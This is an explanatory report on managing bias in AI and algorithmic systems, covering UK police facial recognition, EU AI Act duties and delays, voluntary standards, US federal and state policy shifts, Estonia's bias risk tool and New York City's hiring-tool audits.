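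The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it disappointing that nobody had told it about the bias earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

### Human review and warnings

The Home Office argued that people would catch the software's mistakes. A trained operator and an investigating officer must both check a possible match, and police are supposed to treat it as intelligence rather than evidence. This argument has some merit, since a false match does little harm if an officer promptly rejects it. Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, according to Wilding and Boffey, though nobody knew how many people officers had questioned by mistake.

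Inspectors later found problems with these checks. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, reports that some investigators did not know the results were not evidence. Others checked too little before acting. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on the results that they acted inappropriately.

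This is automation bias, and face matching makes it particularly hard to avoid. The software picks out the most similar faces from millions of photographs, so even a wrong match may look convincing. The reviewer also knows that the computer has already chosen this person.

Review can also reduce mistakes without narrowing the relative gap between groups. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of false matches in every group. At a threshold of 0.80, the false-match rate would fall from 9.9% to about 1% for black women and from 0.1% to 0.01% for white women, but black women would still be 99 times as likely as white women to be falsely matched. Reviewers who see only the people a system selects also can't help those it overlooks, such as the ill patients whom the hospital algorithm scored too low.

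Good review takes time. British police make about 25,000 of these searches a month, so spending even ten minutes reviewing each one would take more than 4,000 hours a month. Organisations can make reviews more effective by asking reviewers to reach their own view before they see the system's score, and by giving them the authority to overrule it. Managers can also add cases with known mistakes, without telling reviewers, to measure how many they catch. If reviewers almost never disagree with the system, either it is extremely accurate or they are not checking its results properly.

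Warnings are the weakest treatment because they depend entirely on the user. After the laboratory's test, the police reissued their training and guidance, but inspectors still found investigators who misunderstood what a match meant. A warning with a specific instruction, such as "Do not arrest anyone on the basis of a match alone", is more useful than "results may be biased", and a supervisor can check whether officers followed the instruction.

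### Collecting sensitive data

An organisation that does not know people's ethnicity or disability will struggle to find out whether its system treats people differently on those grounds. Smart Check's designers left nationality out of the system and still found a large gap by nationality, but only because they could look up applicants' nationalities for the test.

Collecting demographic information has its own risks. The information could leak, or someone could use it to discriminate. Some people also have good historical reasons not to want the government to keep a record of their ethnicity or religion.

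The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits using data about ethnic origin, health, religion, sexual orientation and several other sensitive matters, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Sex, age and nationality are not on the list, so testing for bias against women or older people is legally easier. The original AI Act added an exception that let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

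The amendment in force since July 2026 extends this permission to deployers and to the providers of other AI systems and models. They must show that other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be good enough. They must also restrict access to the data, not share it with other organisations, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The permission does not allow them to use someone's ethnicity to decide that person's application. It also does not require anyone to disclose their ethnicity, so an employer whose applicants leave the question blank will still have little data to test for bias.

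Organisations can sometimes test for bias with less data. The National Physical Laboratory recruited actors and police cadets who agreed to let it use their photographs and described their own ethnicity. For Smart Check, Lighthouse Reports designed the tests, and the city ran them on its own records and returned only totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports could therefore examine the model without seeing anyone's file, but it had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its results.

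### Does fairness cost accuracy?

If developers have already found the most accurate model for a set of data, adding a fairness requirement cannot improve its accuracy on that data and may reduce it. For example, in the National Physical Laboratory's figures, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 on the same software eliminated false matches but reduced correct matches by seven percentage points.

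The loss of accuracy can also be very small. With the lower threshold for group B, nine of the screening tool's wrong decisions become right and ten of its right ones become wrong, so it makes one more error among 1,200 applicants. An employer that cares more about missing good applicants than about a few extra interviews might prefer the fairer version.

The theoretical argument also assumes that nobody can improve the model, which is often untrue. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that, in newer products from the same company, the false-match rate for the worst-served group, West African women aged 65 and over, fell from 1.9% to 0.5% between 2018 and 2024. The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm, which it says has settings with no significant variation between groups. *Accuracy and equitability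 evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* similarly reports no statistically significant differences between groups for another system at two of the three thresholds it considered.

Accuracy figures also depend on the labels. If a test counts prejudiced recruiters' decisions as correct, a model that copies them will score well, and fixing its bias will look like a loss of accuracy. Similarly, a hospital algorithm that better reflected illness could easily have seemed worse to someone who checked only how well it predicted costs.

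Smart Check is weak evidence for either side. The reweighted model did well in testing and badly in the pilot, but the low threshold probably explains much of the poor performance, so the reweighting should not be blamed for all of it. An organisation that says reducing a bias would sacrifice too much should report what it tried, including newer models and better labels, and how many correct decisions each attempt would have lost. The British police had a real loss to report, but they measured it in leads, including false ones.

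## Which laws and standards require bias risk management?

Discrimination law forbids certain results and mostly leaves organisations to decide how to avoid them. A few newer laws also require organisations to look for bias and act on it before anyone complains. ISO 31000, the ISO/IEC specification on unwanted bias and the NIST framework are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

The table lists binding AI rules in the European Union and two American states. Some require much less than risk management.

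| Rule | Who | Main duties | From | If they do not comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 9, 10 and 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Manage risks, examine data for bias, limit feedback loops | December 2027 or August 2028 | Fines, or an order to withdraw the system |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some private deployers | Assess effects on fundamental rights before first use | December 2027 | Penalties set by each country |
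| California employment rules | Employers | Avoid discriminatory tools, keep records for four years | October 2025 | Discrimination claims |
| California privacy rules | Larger businesses | Give notice, offer an opt-out, assess risks | January 2027 for most duties | Fines for each violation |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Businesses that use automated tools for important decisions | Give notice, explain refusals, offer human review | January 2027 | Action by the state's attorney general |

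### What the AI Act requires of providers

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks for as long as the system exists. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, sets out the steps. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. It estimates those risks and also considers foreseeable misuse. For example, the provider of a CV-screening tool may intend recruiters to read every application, but can foresee that busy ones will read only the top of the list. After the system goes on sale, the provider updates its assessment with what it learns from monitoring.

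The provider must then take measures until the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who makes this judgment, but it will usually be the provider, since most providers assess their own compliance.

Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. This limit is sensible for risks outside the provider's control, such as a recruiter's prejudice against foreigners. A provider could also argue that the limit excludes a bias that is too expensive to fix, but that argument is weak whenever a warning to users would help, because information counts as a way to reduce risk.

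Article 10 covers the data that developers use to train, validate and test a system. According to the European Commission's text, providers have to examine the data for bias and also consider where the data came from, how people labelled them, and what the provider assumes they measure. This last duty could have helped with the hospital algorithm, because its developers would have had to state their assumption that cost was a measure of need.

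The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also suit the people and places the system is meant for, so data on German applicants alone may not be good enough for a tool used in Portugal. For systems that use hand-written rules instead of training, these duties apply only to the test data.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate the risk of feedback loops or reduce it as far as possible. In a feedback loop, a system's output changes the data it later learns from, such as when a model's low ratings lead a company to watch some workers more closely.

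A model that its provider retrains once a year can develop the same feedback loop, but it isn't clear that such a model "continues to learn" in Article 15's sense. Article 10 partly covers this case because it requires the provider to examine the new training data for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs.

Article 15 also requires providers to declare a system's accuracy in the instructions for use. One overall figure can hide a high error rate for a small group. Article 13 requires providers to report performance on specific groups, but only "when appropriate".

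### What the AI Act requires of deployers

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how a system may affect fundamental rights before they first use it. It covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. As the European Commission's *Article 27* shows, the assessment has to describe:

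- how, how often and for how long the deployer will use the system
- which groups it is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them
- how people will oversee it
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The deployer can reuse an earlier assessment for a similar case, including one by the provider, but must update anything that is no longer accurate.

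A private company that screens its own job applicants normally doesn't have to do any of this. It has lighter duties, such as following the provider's instructions, monitoring the tool and assigning competent people to oversee it. This gap is odd because the Act treats hiring as a high-risk use, and the employer knows much more than the provider about who applies and how its recruiters use the scores.

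Article 27 also sets no criterion for acceptable risk. A city could submit a form reporting that its benefit model puts disabled people at serious risk and then start using the model, although discrimination law might still stop it.

The July 2026 amendment lets deployers refer to parts of their data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law already requires for risky uses of personal data. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but an assessment written to protect privacy may contain little about whether a model misses qualified women. A deployer that mainly copies from it could easily overlook bias.

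### The delay to 2027 and 2028

Most rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them a few days before that date. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, credit and welfare. For AI in products that need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

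Lawmakers delayed the requirements because the technical standards and many of the national authorities were not ready. A provider can't easily show that its data is "sufficiently representative" when no standard explains how, and a company that guessed wrong might have to redo expensive work. But rejected applicants and benefit claimants, who did nothing to cause the delay, have to wait another 16 months for the protection.

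The rules for older systems may matter more than the delay. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain that a provider that lawfully sells even one unit before the deadline can go on selling the same model afterwards. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting Articles 9, 10 or 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

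This exemption makes sense for machines already built, but it gives software providers a reason to avoid redesigning their products, even to make them fairer. An important dispute could arise over whether retraining a model on better data counts as a significant change in design.

Once the rules apply, most violations carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024). The limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for small companies. The amendment extends the lower limit to somewhat bigger companies, so one with a turnover of €100 million and a few hundred staff would now face a maximum of €3 million instead of €15 million.

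Article 27 is not on the list of provisions that carry these fines, so each country decides how to punish a deployer that skips its assessment. However, the amendment allows the same fines for breaking any applicable rule if the EU's AI Office supervises the system.

The amendment also changed how equality bodies obtain a provider's records. They now request the records from the market surveillance authority, which must supply them without undue delay and ask the company for them if necessary. This may help a small equality body with no experience of dealing with software companies. It also makes the body depend on another authority, although the body keeps any power it has under other laws to ask the company directly.

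European organisations need to consider bias before 2027 because discrimination and data protection law already apply to hiring tools and credit models. The largest online platforms also already have to assess risks to fundamental rights under the EU's Digital Services Act.

### Why ISO 31000 was not enough

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a product that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law, so an authority has to prove that it does not. The standard has to match the law closely to have this effect.

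ISO 31000 does not require bias risk management, because it concerns risks to an organisation's objectives. In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that ISO and IEC's work on AI in general also tends to protect the organisations that use AI, whereas the Act protects the people AI affects.

Insurance against discrimination lawsuits is a valid risk treatment under ISO 31000, but it would not be enough under Article 9 of the EU AI Act, which requires the provider to reduce the risk to the applicant.

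ISO 31000 also contains only guidance. The Joint Research Centre points out that a document of recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity, because nobody can check whether a product meets it. A standard for the Act must set requirements for the product itself, from its first design to its use, and require evidence that the provider's measures work. The standards for medical devices and other products are closer to this, but most were written to address injuries and would need rules on fundamental rights.

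Similar objections apply to newer documents. The Commission did not consider ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, close enough to the quality management system in the Act. Europe has adopted the ISO/IEC document on unwanted bias, but Davis and Schmidt note that it is a technical specification rather than a standard. A provider can still use these documents, and much of the work will carry over, but the provider can't rely on them to shift the burden of proof.

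### Which European standards are ready

The first standard for the EU AI Act, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a set of requirements and guidance for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the standard became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

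EN 18286 covers quality management, which is how a provider organises its work, for example who approves a release and who keeps the records. Following it therefore supports a presumption about the provider's procedures, but not about whether the provider has found and reduced the bias in its hiring tool. The two standards most relevant to finding and reducing bias, prEN 18228 on risk management and prEN 18283 on bias, are still drafts, as "pr" indicates.

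German organisations could comment on the risk management draft until 11 November 2026, according to a listing by DIN, Germany's standards body. DIN's project page for the bias draft, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists that document's date as November 2026. After the comments, the standards bodies have to publish a final text and the Commission has to check it against the Act. EN 18286 took about three months from adoption to citation, so both standards could be ready before December 2027. Providers would then have little time to apply them.

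To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that AI standards could skip the final vote if the consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the consultation would then go into the next version of the standard. The standards bodies call this exceptional and temporary. The decision is understandable given the deadline, but a standard could take effect with a serious gap on bias that a group had already spotted.

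### The NIST framework and its bias report

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act. Its best-known guidance is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. It has four functions, which an employer with a screening tool could apply as follows:

- **Govern:** decide who is responsible for the tool and who can stop it.
- **Map:** work out whom the tool affects and how it could harm them.
- **Measure:** test it, including for fairness and bias, and document the results.
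- **Manage:** deal with the most important risks and keep monitoring.

NIST's framework lists "fair – with harmful bias managed" as one characteristic of trustworthy AI, along with others such as safety, security and privacy. It sets no limits on bias, and NIST recognises that the characteristics can conflict. An employer could follow the framework carefully and still accept a 15-point gap.

In March 2022, NIST published a separate report on bias, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Special Publication 1270). In it, Reva Schwartz and colleagues sort bias into three kinds. Systemic bias comes from the rules and habits of institutions, which can disadvantage a group even if nobody is prejudiced. Statistical and computational bias comes from unrepresentative data and from errors in models. Human bias comes from how people think, for example when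 a recruiter trusts a score too much.

Schwartz and colleagues mainly argue that organisations concentrate on statistical bias because it is the easiest to measure. A developer might balance the numbers of men and women in a hiring tool's data, while the employer still requires years of continuous service and its recruiters still defer to the tool's ranking. The report therefore gives guidance on human factors as well as on data and testing. As its title suggests, it is a step towards a standard, and it contains no requirements that an auditor could check.

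Voluntary frameworks can gain legal force when a law refers to them. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives a company a defence if it finds a violation through internal review while substantially following NIST's guidance on generative AI. The law's rule on bias forbids only developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact alone doesn't prove that intent.

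### The federal turn since 2025

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules as far as the law allows. He argued in the order that these rules push employers to consider race and balance their workforces to avoid lawsuits. In September 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, told staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. The EEOC had already removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website in January.

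The order cannot repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so a rejected applicant can still sue an employer. But she has to pay for the case herself and find out how the tool treated other applicants, which the EEOC could use its own powers to investigate.

The federal retreat from disparate impact matters more where individuals can't sue. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for the police forces and other organisations it funds. The Supreme Court had ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that individuals cannot sue to enforce such rules. The department was therefore the main body that could have used them against a police force whose software unintentionally flags black residents too often.

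In July 2025, the White House used its AI plan to tell NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion. The effect depends on how NIST carries this out. The framework calls for diverse teams and inclusive workforce practices, and NIST could delete those passages without changing the instruction to test for bias. Deleting them would still do some damage, because a team with varied backgrounds is more likely to think of hazards such as caste bias.

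NIST has not yet published the revised framework, and its newer work has mostly covered other subjects. In December 2025 it published a draft on AI and cybersecurity, and in April 2026 it announced plans for guidance on AI in critical infrastructure.

On the same day as the plan, Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, when asked for pictures. That December, the White House budget office issued instructions that rely largely on documents from the vendor and a way for users to report problems. A vendor that breaks the terms can lose its contract and have to pay for shutting the system down.

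The order uses "bias" mainly to mean political slant, which is a real problem in a government chatbot. A picture of a black Viking king is a factual error if the user asked for historical accuracy. But a politically neutral model could still rank women's CVs too low. Critics object that officials who decide what counts as ideology can pressure companies to suit the government of the day. The order reduces this danger a little by letting vendors comply by disclosing information such as the instructions they give a model.

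Federal agencies must still test high-impact AI systems before using them, assess the effects and monitor the results, under instructions from April 2025. Those instructions dropped the previous administration's separate requirement to look for and mitigate algorithmic discrimination.

A 2024 federal rule under the Affordable Care Act goes further. It gave hospitals and insurers until May 2025 to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The hospital algorithm that predicted costs did not use race, so a search for such tools could have missed it.

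### Is the retreat justified?

The best argument for the retreat is that a disparity alone doesn't show wrongdoing. If qualified people make up a larger share of one group, a fair tool will select a larger share of that group. An employer that fears a lawsuit over the difference may quietly adjust its results by race, which is itself unlawful. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had thrown out a firefighter promotion test because no black candidate scored high enough for promotion. The Supreme Court held that this discriminated against the candidates who had done well, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case.

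However, disparate-impact law already lets an employer defend a test that is related to the job and necessary for the business. A rule that covers only intentional discrimination would also miss the worst cases of AI bias. Nobody intended the hospital algorithm to send fewer ill black patients to the care programme, and without disparate-impact liability, a hospital has less legal reason to check for this kind of bias.

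*Ricci* gives employers a reason to manage bias early. The Court objected to changing the outcome after people had taken the test and expected the results to count, but not to considering fairness while designing a test. A company that examines a screening tool before any real applicant uses it, and replaces a bad proxy in every applicant's assessment, faces much less legal risk than one that reorders a list of names.

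### Colorado and California

Colorado passed the first broad American law on AI discrimination in May 2024. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have needed regular impact assessments and a risk management programme, which they could have based on the NIST framework. When Governor Jared Polis signed the law, he objected that it regulated the results of AI regardless of intent, and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect.

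The law never took effect. Legislators first postponed it from February to June 2026. In December 2025, Trump singled out the law in an order, warning that it might force AI models to produce false results to avoid different outcomes for protected groups. The order also set up a federal team to challenge state AI laws in court. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and the Justice Department joined the case.

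In May 2026, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the duty of care and the requirements for risk management programmes and impact assessments. Businesses that use automated tools for important decisions will instead have to tell people when they do so, explain refusals, and let people correct wrong data and ask for a human review.

The new law is cheaper to follow, especially for a small firm that buys one tool and can't examine the model. An explanation can also help someone whose file contains a mistake, but it does little about bias. A rejected applicant who learns that the tool marked her down for a career break still doesn't know whether it did this to women more than men. Finding out would mean comparing the results of many applicants, which the law no longer requires anyone to do.

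The warning about false results is partly right, because forcing equal selection rates on groups with different base rates can make a tool less accurate. But when a tool misses more of the qualified people in one group than in another, correcting that can make its results more accurate.

California has kept more of its rules. Regulations in force since October 2025 confirm that state employment law covers automated tools and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. They don't require bias testing, but if an applicant sues, the court can consider whether the employer tested, how recently and thoroughly, and what it did about the results. This gives employers a reason to test without prescribing a method. A cautious lawyer may still worry that testing will create evidence of a problem that the company then fails to fix.

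California's privacy regulator has separate rules for larger businesses that use automated tools for decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education or health care. The rules apply when a tool replaces or nearly replaces human judgement. From January 2027, people will have the right to be notified, to learn how the tool reached a decision and, in many cases, to opt out. An employer doesn't have to offer an opt-out from a hiring tool that works for its purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. It is hard to show that a tool meets those conditions without testing it.

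These businesses must also assess the risks to people's privacy. For uses that began before the rules, the deadline is the end of 2027. The businesses may consider discrimination as one of the harms, but they don't have to. New York City, by contrast, requires yearly bias audits of some hiring tools.

### Voluntary frameworks for bias

The engineers' association IEEE published its *Standard for Algorithmic Bias Considerations*, IEEE 7003-2024, in January 2025. An organisation that follows it keeps a "bias profile", a record of its decisions about bias throughout a system's life. The profile covers who could be affected, how well the data represent them, and how the organisation evaluates the system. It also covers drift, which occurs when the people a system is used on, or the conditions it is used in, change until its old test results no longer apply.

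The draft European bias standard uses the same term for a similar record. The European version would go into documents that an authority can demand, whereas the IEEE version stays with the organisation unless a customer asks for it in a contract. IEEE 7003 also lets the organisation decide which biases are acceptable.

*Confronting Bias*, a 2021 framework from BSA, a trade association for large software companies, is older and easier to start using. It is organised as an impact assessment, with questions and suggested practices for a system's design, development and deployment. Most usefully, it separates the developer's responsibilities from the deployer's. For example, the developer of a general hiring tool can document the training data but may never see how a customer sets the cut-off score.

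BSA, a software industry group, has an obvious interest in showing that companies can manage bias themselves, and its framework requires no outside check. That doesn't make its advice bad, and BSA has also supported laws that would require impact assessments for high-risk uses. An employer could use the BSA questions to divide the work with its supplier, SP 1270 to look for sources of bias beyond the data, and an IEEE profile to keep records. The employer would still have to set its own limits on bias, and it would face no consequences for choosing badly unless an applicant or a regulator could act under another law.

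## What happens when organisations manage bias as a risk?

Organisations seldom publish their bias risk registers, so most evidence of what happens in practice comes from trials, official audits and outside researchers. Estonia has published a complete procedure and a report on its first trial. New York City has required bias audits of some hiring tools since 2023, and several teams have studied the results.

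### Estonia's bias risk tool

The Estonian company Cybernetica developed the tool for the country's Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs. It consists of a handbook on bias, instructions and a spreadsheet workbook. Cybernetica's *Understanding AI bias* mentions plans for a web version of the workbook.

*Algorithmic bias risk management* (Bogdanov, Etti and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps for managing bias as a risk. For example, if a city wants software that estimates how likely each benefit applicant is to commit fraud, the system's owner starts by filling in a "passport". This records the software's version, who built it, who operates it and whom its decisions affect. It also records the direct goal, such as ranking applications by fraud risk, and the indirect goal, such as reducing wrong payments. The version matters because the software may change, and later readers need to know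 which version the team assessed.

For each way the city will use AI, the team then describes what triggers the system, what data goes in, what comes out and what people do with the result. The handbook compares a fraud system that lists suspects with one that gives every client a score. Both may use the same calculation, but the second also scores people nobody suspects. The team also notes whether officials think about the result or just confirm it. It records whether an outside company runs the model, because that company could change the model without the city knowing.

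The organisation then lists the threats, each of which must describe how an event or a short chain of events causes a particular kind of harm. The city's team might write that the model scores people with foreign names too high, so officials hold back their payments and those people fall behind on rent.

The team drops threats that fall below a threshold it has chosen in advance. For each remaining threat, it records what would have to happen for the harm to occur, whether anything similar has happened elsewhere, which laws the harm might break and what safeguards already exist. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest describing 10 to 30 threats per system.

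Each team member first scores every threat privately for impact and likelihood, so that a junior analyst doesn't copy the head of department. The team then agrees on a final score, which can be the average on an evenly spaced scale or the most common score on other scales. Either method can hide a useful disagreement. If three people give an impact of 2 and a lawyer gives 5, the most common score is 2, although the lawyer may be the only one who knows how hard it is to recover a lost home. The workbook displays the spread of scores, and under the instructions, each person adds a sentence or two of explanation if possible. The team should read these explanations before agreeing on a final score.

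For significant risks, the team looks for measures it can afford, such as retraining the model or having an official check high scores. It scores the risk again as if the measures were in place, and records whether the remaining risk is acceptable and why. Finally, someone with authority to accept risks for the organisation decides whether to deploy the system, deploy it with changes or withdraw it, and confirms the decision, for example with a digital signature. The form separates essential changes from those that can wait.

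The second score is a forecast, and a team that has just spent weeks on a project may easily imagine that its safeguards will work. The handbook recommends monitoring the system's outputs, but its instructions don't require the team to compare the forecast with what happened.

The advice on when to give up a system is also hard to apply. Bogdanov and colleagues write that the remaining risk may be too high if nobody can rule out that the system's bias will injure or kill someone. Taken literally, this would exclude most medical AI, since no test can rule out such harm. Their statement that reducing risks to nearly zero may be unrealistic is a better guide for a hospital.

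### Which threats the tool leaves out

Under the tool's instructions, teams assess threats that could foreseeably arise during the system's lifetime and "result in real harm". A threat qualifies only if it could cause harm, even if none has happened yet. Teams would therefore normally exclude unequal treatment that leaves nobody worse off before scoring the threats.

An earlier step removes more, because teams are supposed to leave out any use of AI whose output doesn't affect decisions about people, organisations or groups. This could exclude a government chatbot that only answers questions, even if it gave worse answers in Russian than in Estonian. Yet the handbook lists this kind of unequal service as a threat, so a team that has read both documents may not know which to follow.

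The handbook's sample thresholds concern deaths, damaged health, failed businesses, lost money and lost jobs, and none of them fits a system that demeans people. Bogdanov and colleagues recognise this difficulty. They consider damage to autonomy and privacy at least as important as material damage, but note that risk analysts are often clearer about material damage.

Thresholds based on a share of all users can also hide serious harm to a small group. One sample threshold is met when bias causes unreasonable financial losses for 0.1% of users, which is 100 people in a service with 100,000 users. If 500 of those users were blind and 90 of them suffered such losses, almost a fifth of blind users would be harmed, but the threat would still fall below the threshold. Another sample threshold, under which 0.5% of the population lose their jobs each year, would mean nearly 7,000 people in Estonia.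 Organisations choose their own thresholds, and they would do better to set them for each at-risk group.

### Three public bodies try the tool

*Report of the Testing the Public ADM Systems in Estonia* (2025), from Estonia's Gender Equality and Equal Treatment Commissioner's Office, describes a trial on three real projects. Participants had about two weeks to try the materials and were then interviewed for about an hour.

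| Public body | System | Who filled in the workbook | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agricultural agency | Helps committees compare grant applicants' business plans | A project manager, mostly alone | 17 to 18 hours, including preparation |
| Foreign Ministry | A chatbot that answers the public's questions | Staff working with the developer | About half a working day for a first version |
| Economics ministry and Statistics Estonia | Estimates how viable a company is, for its owner | Mostly one person at Statistics Estonia | Moderate |

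All three found the structure useful and said it drew their attention to risks they had not explicitly discussed before. This is probably the best argument for such a tool, because a project manager who has to write down who could lose a grant will at least think about it.

The tool worked less well as a group exercise. The private scoring is only useful with several people, but at the agricultural agency neither technical experts nor users of the system were available. The project manager planned to bring in colleagues later. The Foreign Ministry's team filled in the workbook, then used the long handbook to check whether it had missed anything. At Statistics Estonia, participants wanted the form to distinguish the data that trained the model from the data it receives in use, because differences between the two can create new bias.

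The Foreign Ministry's team also had trouble with the idea of residual risk. It considered some risks, such as the chatbot giving people false information, unacceptable at any level, so it saw no sense in scoring and accepting what remained. The instructions' answer to a similar question is that a risk-free life is "either fundamentally impossible or prohibitively expensive". That is true, and a chatbot will sometimes be wrong, but the ministry's instinct is reasonable if it means that staff must correct every mistake they learn about. The workbook could include that promise next to an honest estimate of how many mistakes to expect.

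The trial couldn't show whether the tool reduces bias, and its organisers didn't intend it to. They asked whether the materials were clear and practical, and nobody measured the systems' outputs before and after. The grant system was still in development, and the chatbot was still being tested and introduced. Because the participants had volunteered and the organisations behind the report belonged to the same project as the tool, the criticisms are more convincing than the praise. The project used the criticisms to revise the materials.

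### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Since July 2023, employers have needed an independent audit from the past year before using certain automated tools to screen applicants or choose people for promotion. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

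The audit compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. Its main figure is the impact ratio, the same ratio of selection rates that the four-fifths rule uses.

The law doesn't set a minimum ratio. An employer whose tool scores 0.3 can publish that figure and keep using the tool, unless another discrimination law prohibits it. In ISO 31000's terms, the city requires a small part of risk analysis but not acceptance criteria or treatment. Supporters hoped publicity would be enough, because applicants could avoid biased tools and employers would look for fairer ones.

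For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students looked for the audits as if they were applying for jobs, a few months after the law took effect. They spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers and found that 18 had published an audit and 13 had published a notice about their tools. Only 11 had published both. Even among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, the students found 14 audits and 12 notices.

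The other employers did not necessarily break the law, even though these numbers look bad. An employer might not use such a tool, might not have heard of the law, or might have decided that its tool falls outside it. It might still be looking for an auditor, or it might send its notices by email, which the students couldn't see because they did not apply. It might have posted everything where the students didn't find it, or paid for an audit and hidden the result. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

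The law makes this uncertainty hard to avoid. It applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. When the researchers wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One of the others had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. That change was an effect of the law, but it reduced bias only if whatever replaced the tools was less biased.

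Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below the four-fifths level of 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with bad results may have kept them private, since an audit can help someone suing for discrimination. The penalty for one continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a lawsuit can cost much more.

Interviews support the less flattering explanation. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had not created an effective audit system. Auditors told them that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Stricter rules would bring auditors more work, but they gain little by saying that their own clients hide results.

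### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting the audits published up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. In this larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparing groups by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

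The true ratios may be lower or higher, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.9 for women, while another 50 applicants don't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, women's selection rate would be 45 ÷ 150 = 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. If the tool advanced them all, the rate would be 95 ÷ 150 = 63%, and the ratio would be 1.27.

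With this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could check might be below 0.8. They acknowledge that this relies on an extreme assumption, that the missing applicants all belonged to the same group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%. That is still far too high to treat a published ratio of 0.9 as proof that a tool is fair.

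Complete data can also give a misleading ratio. For tools that produce scores, the law bases the ratio on the share of each group that scores above the median, which may be far from the employer's real cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates parity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 18 of them are men, women are selected at one-ninth of the men's rate, and the audit would not show this.

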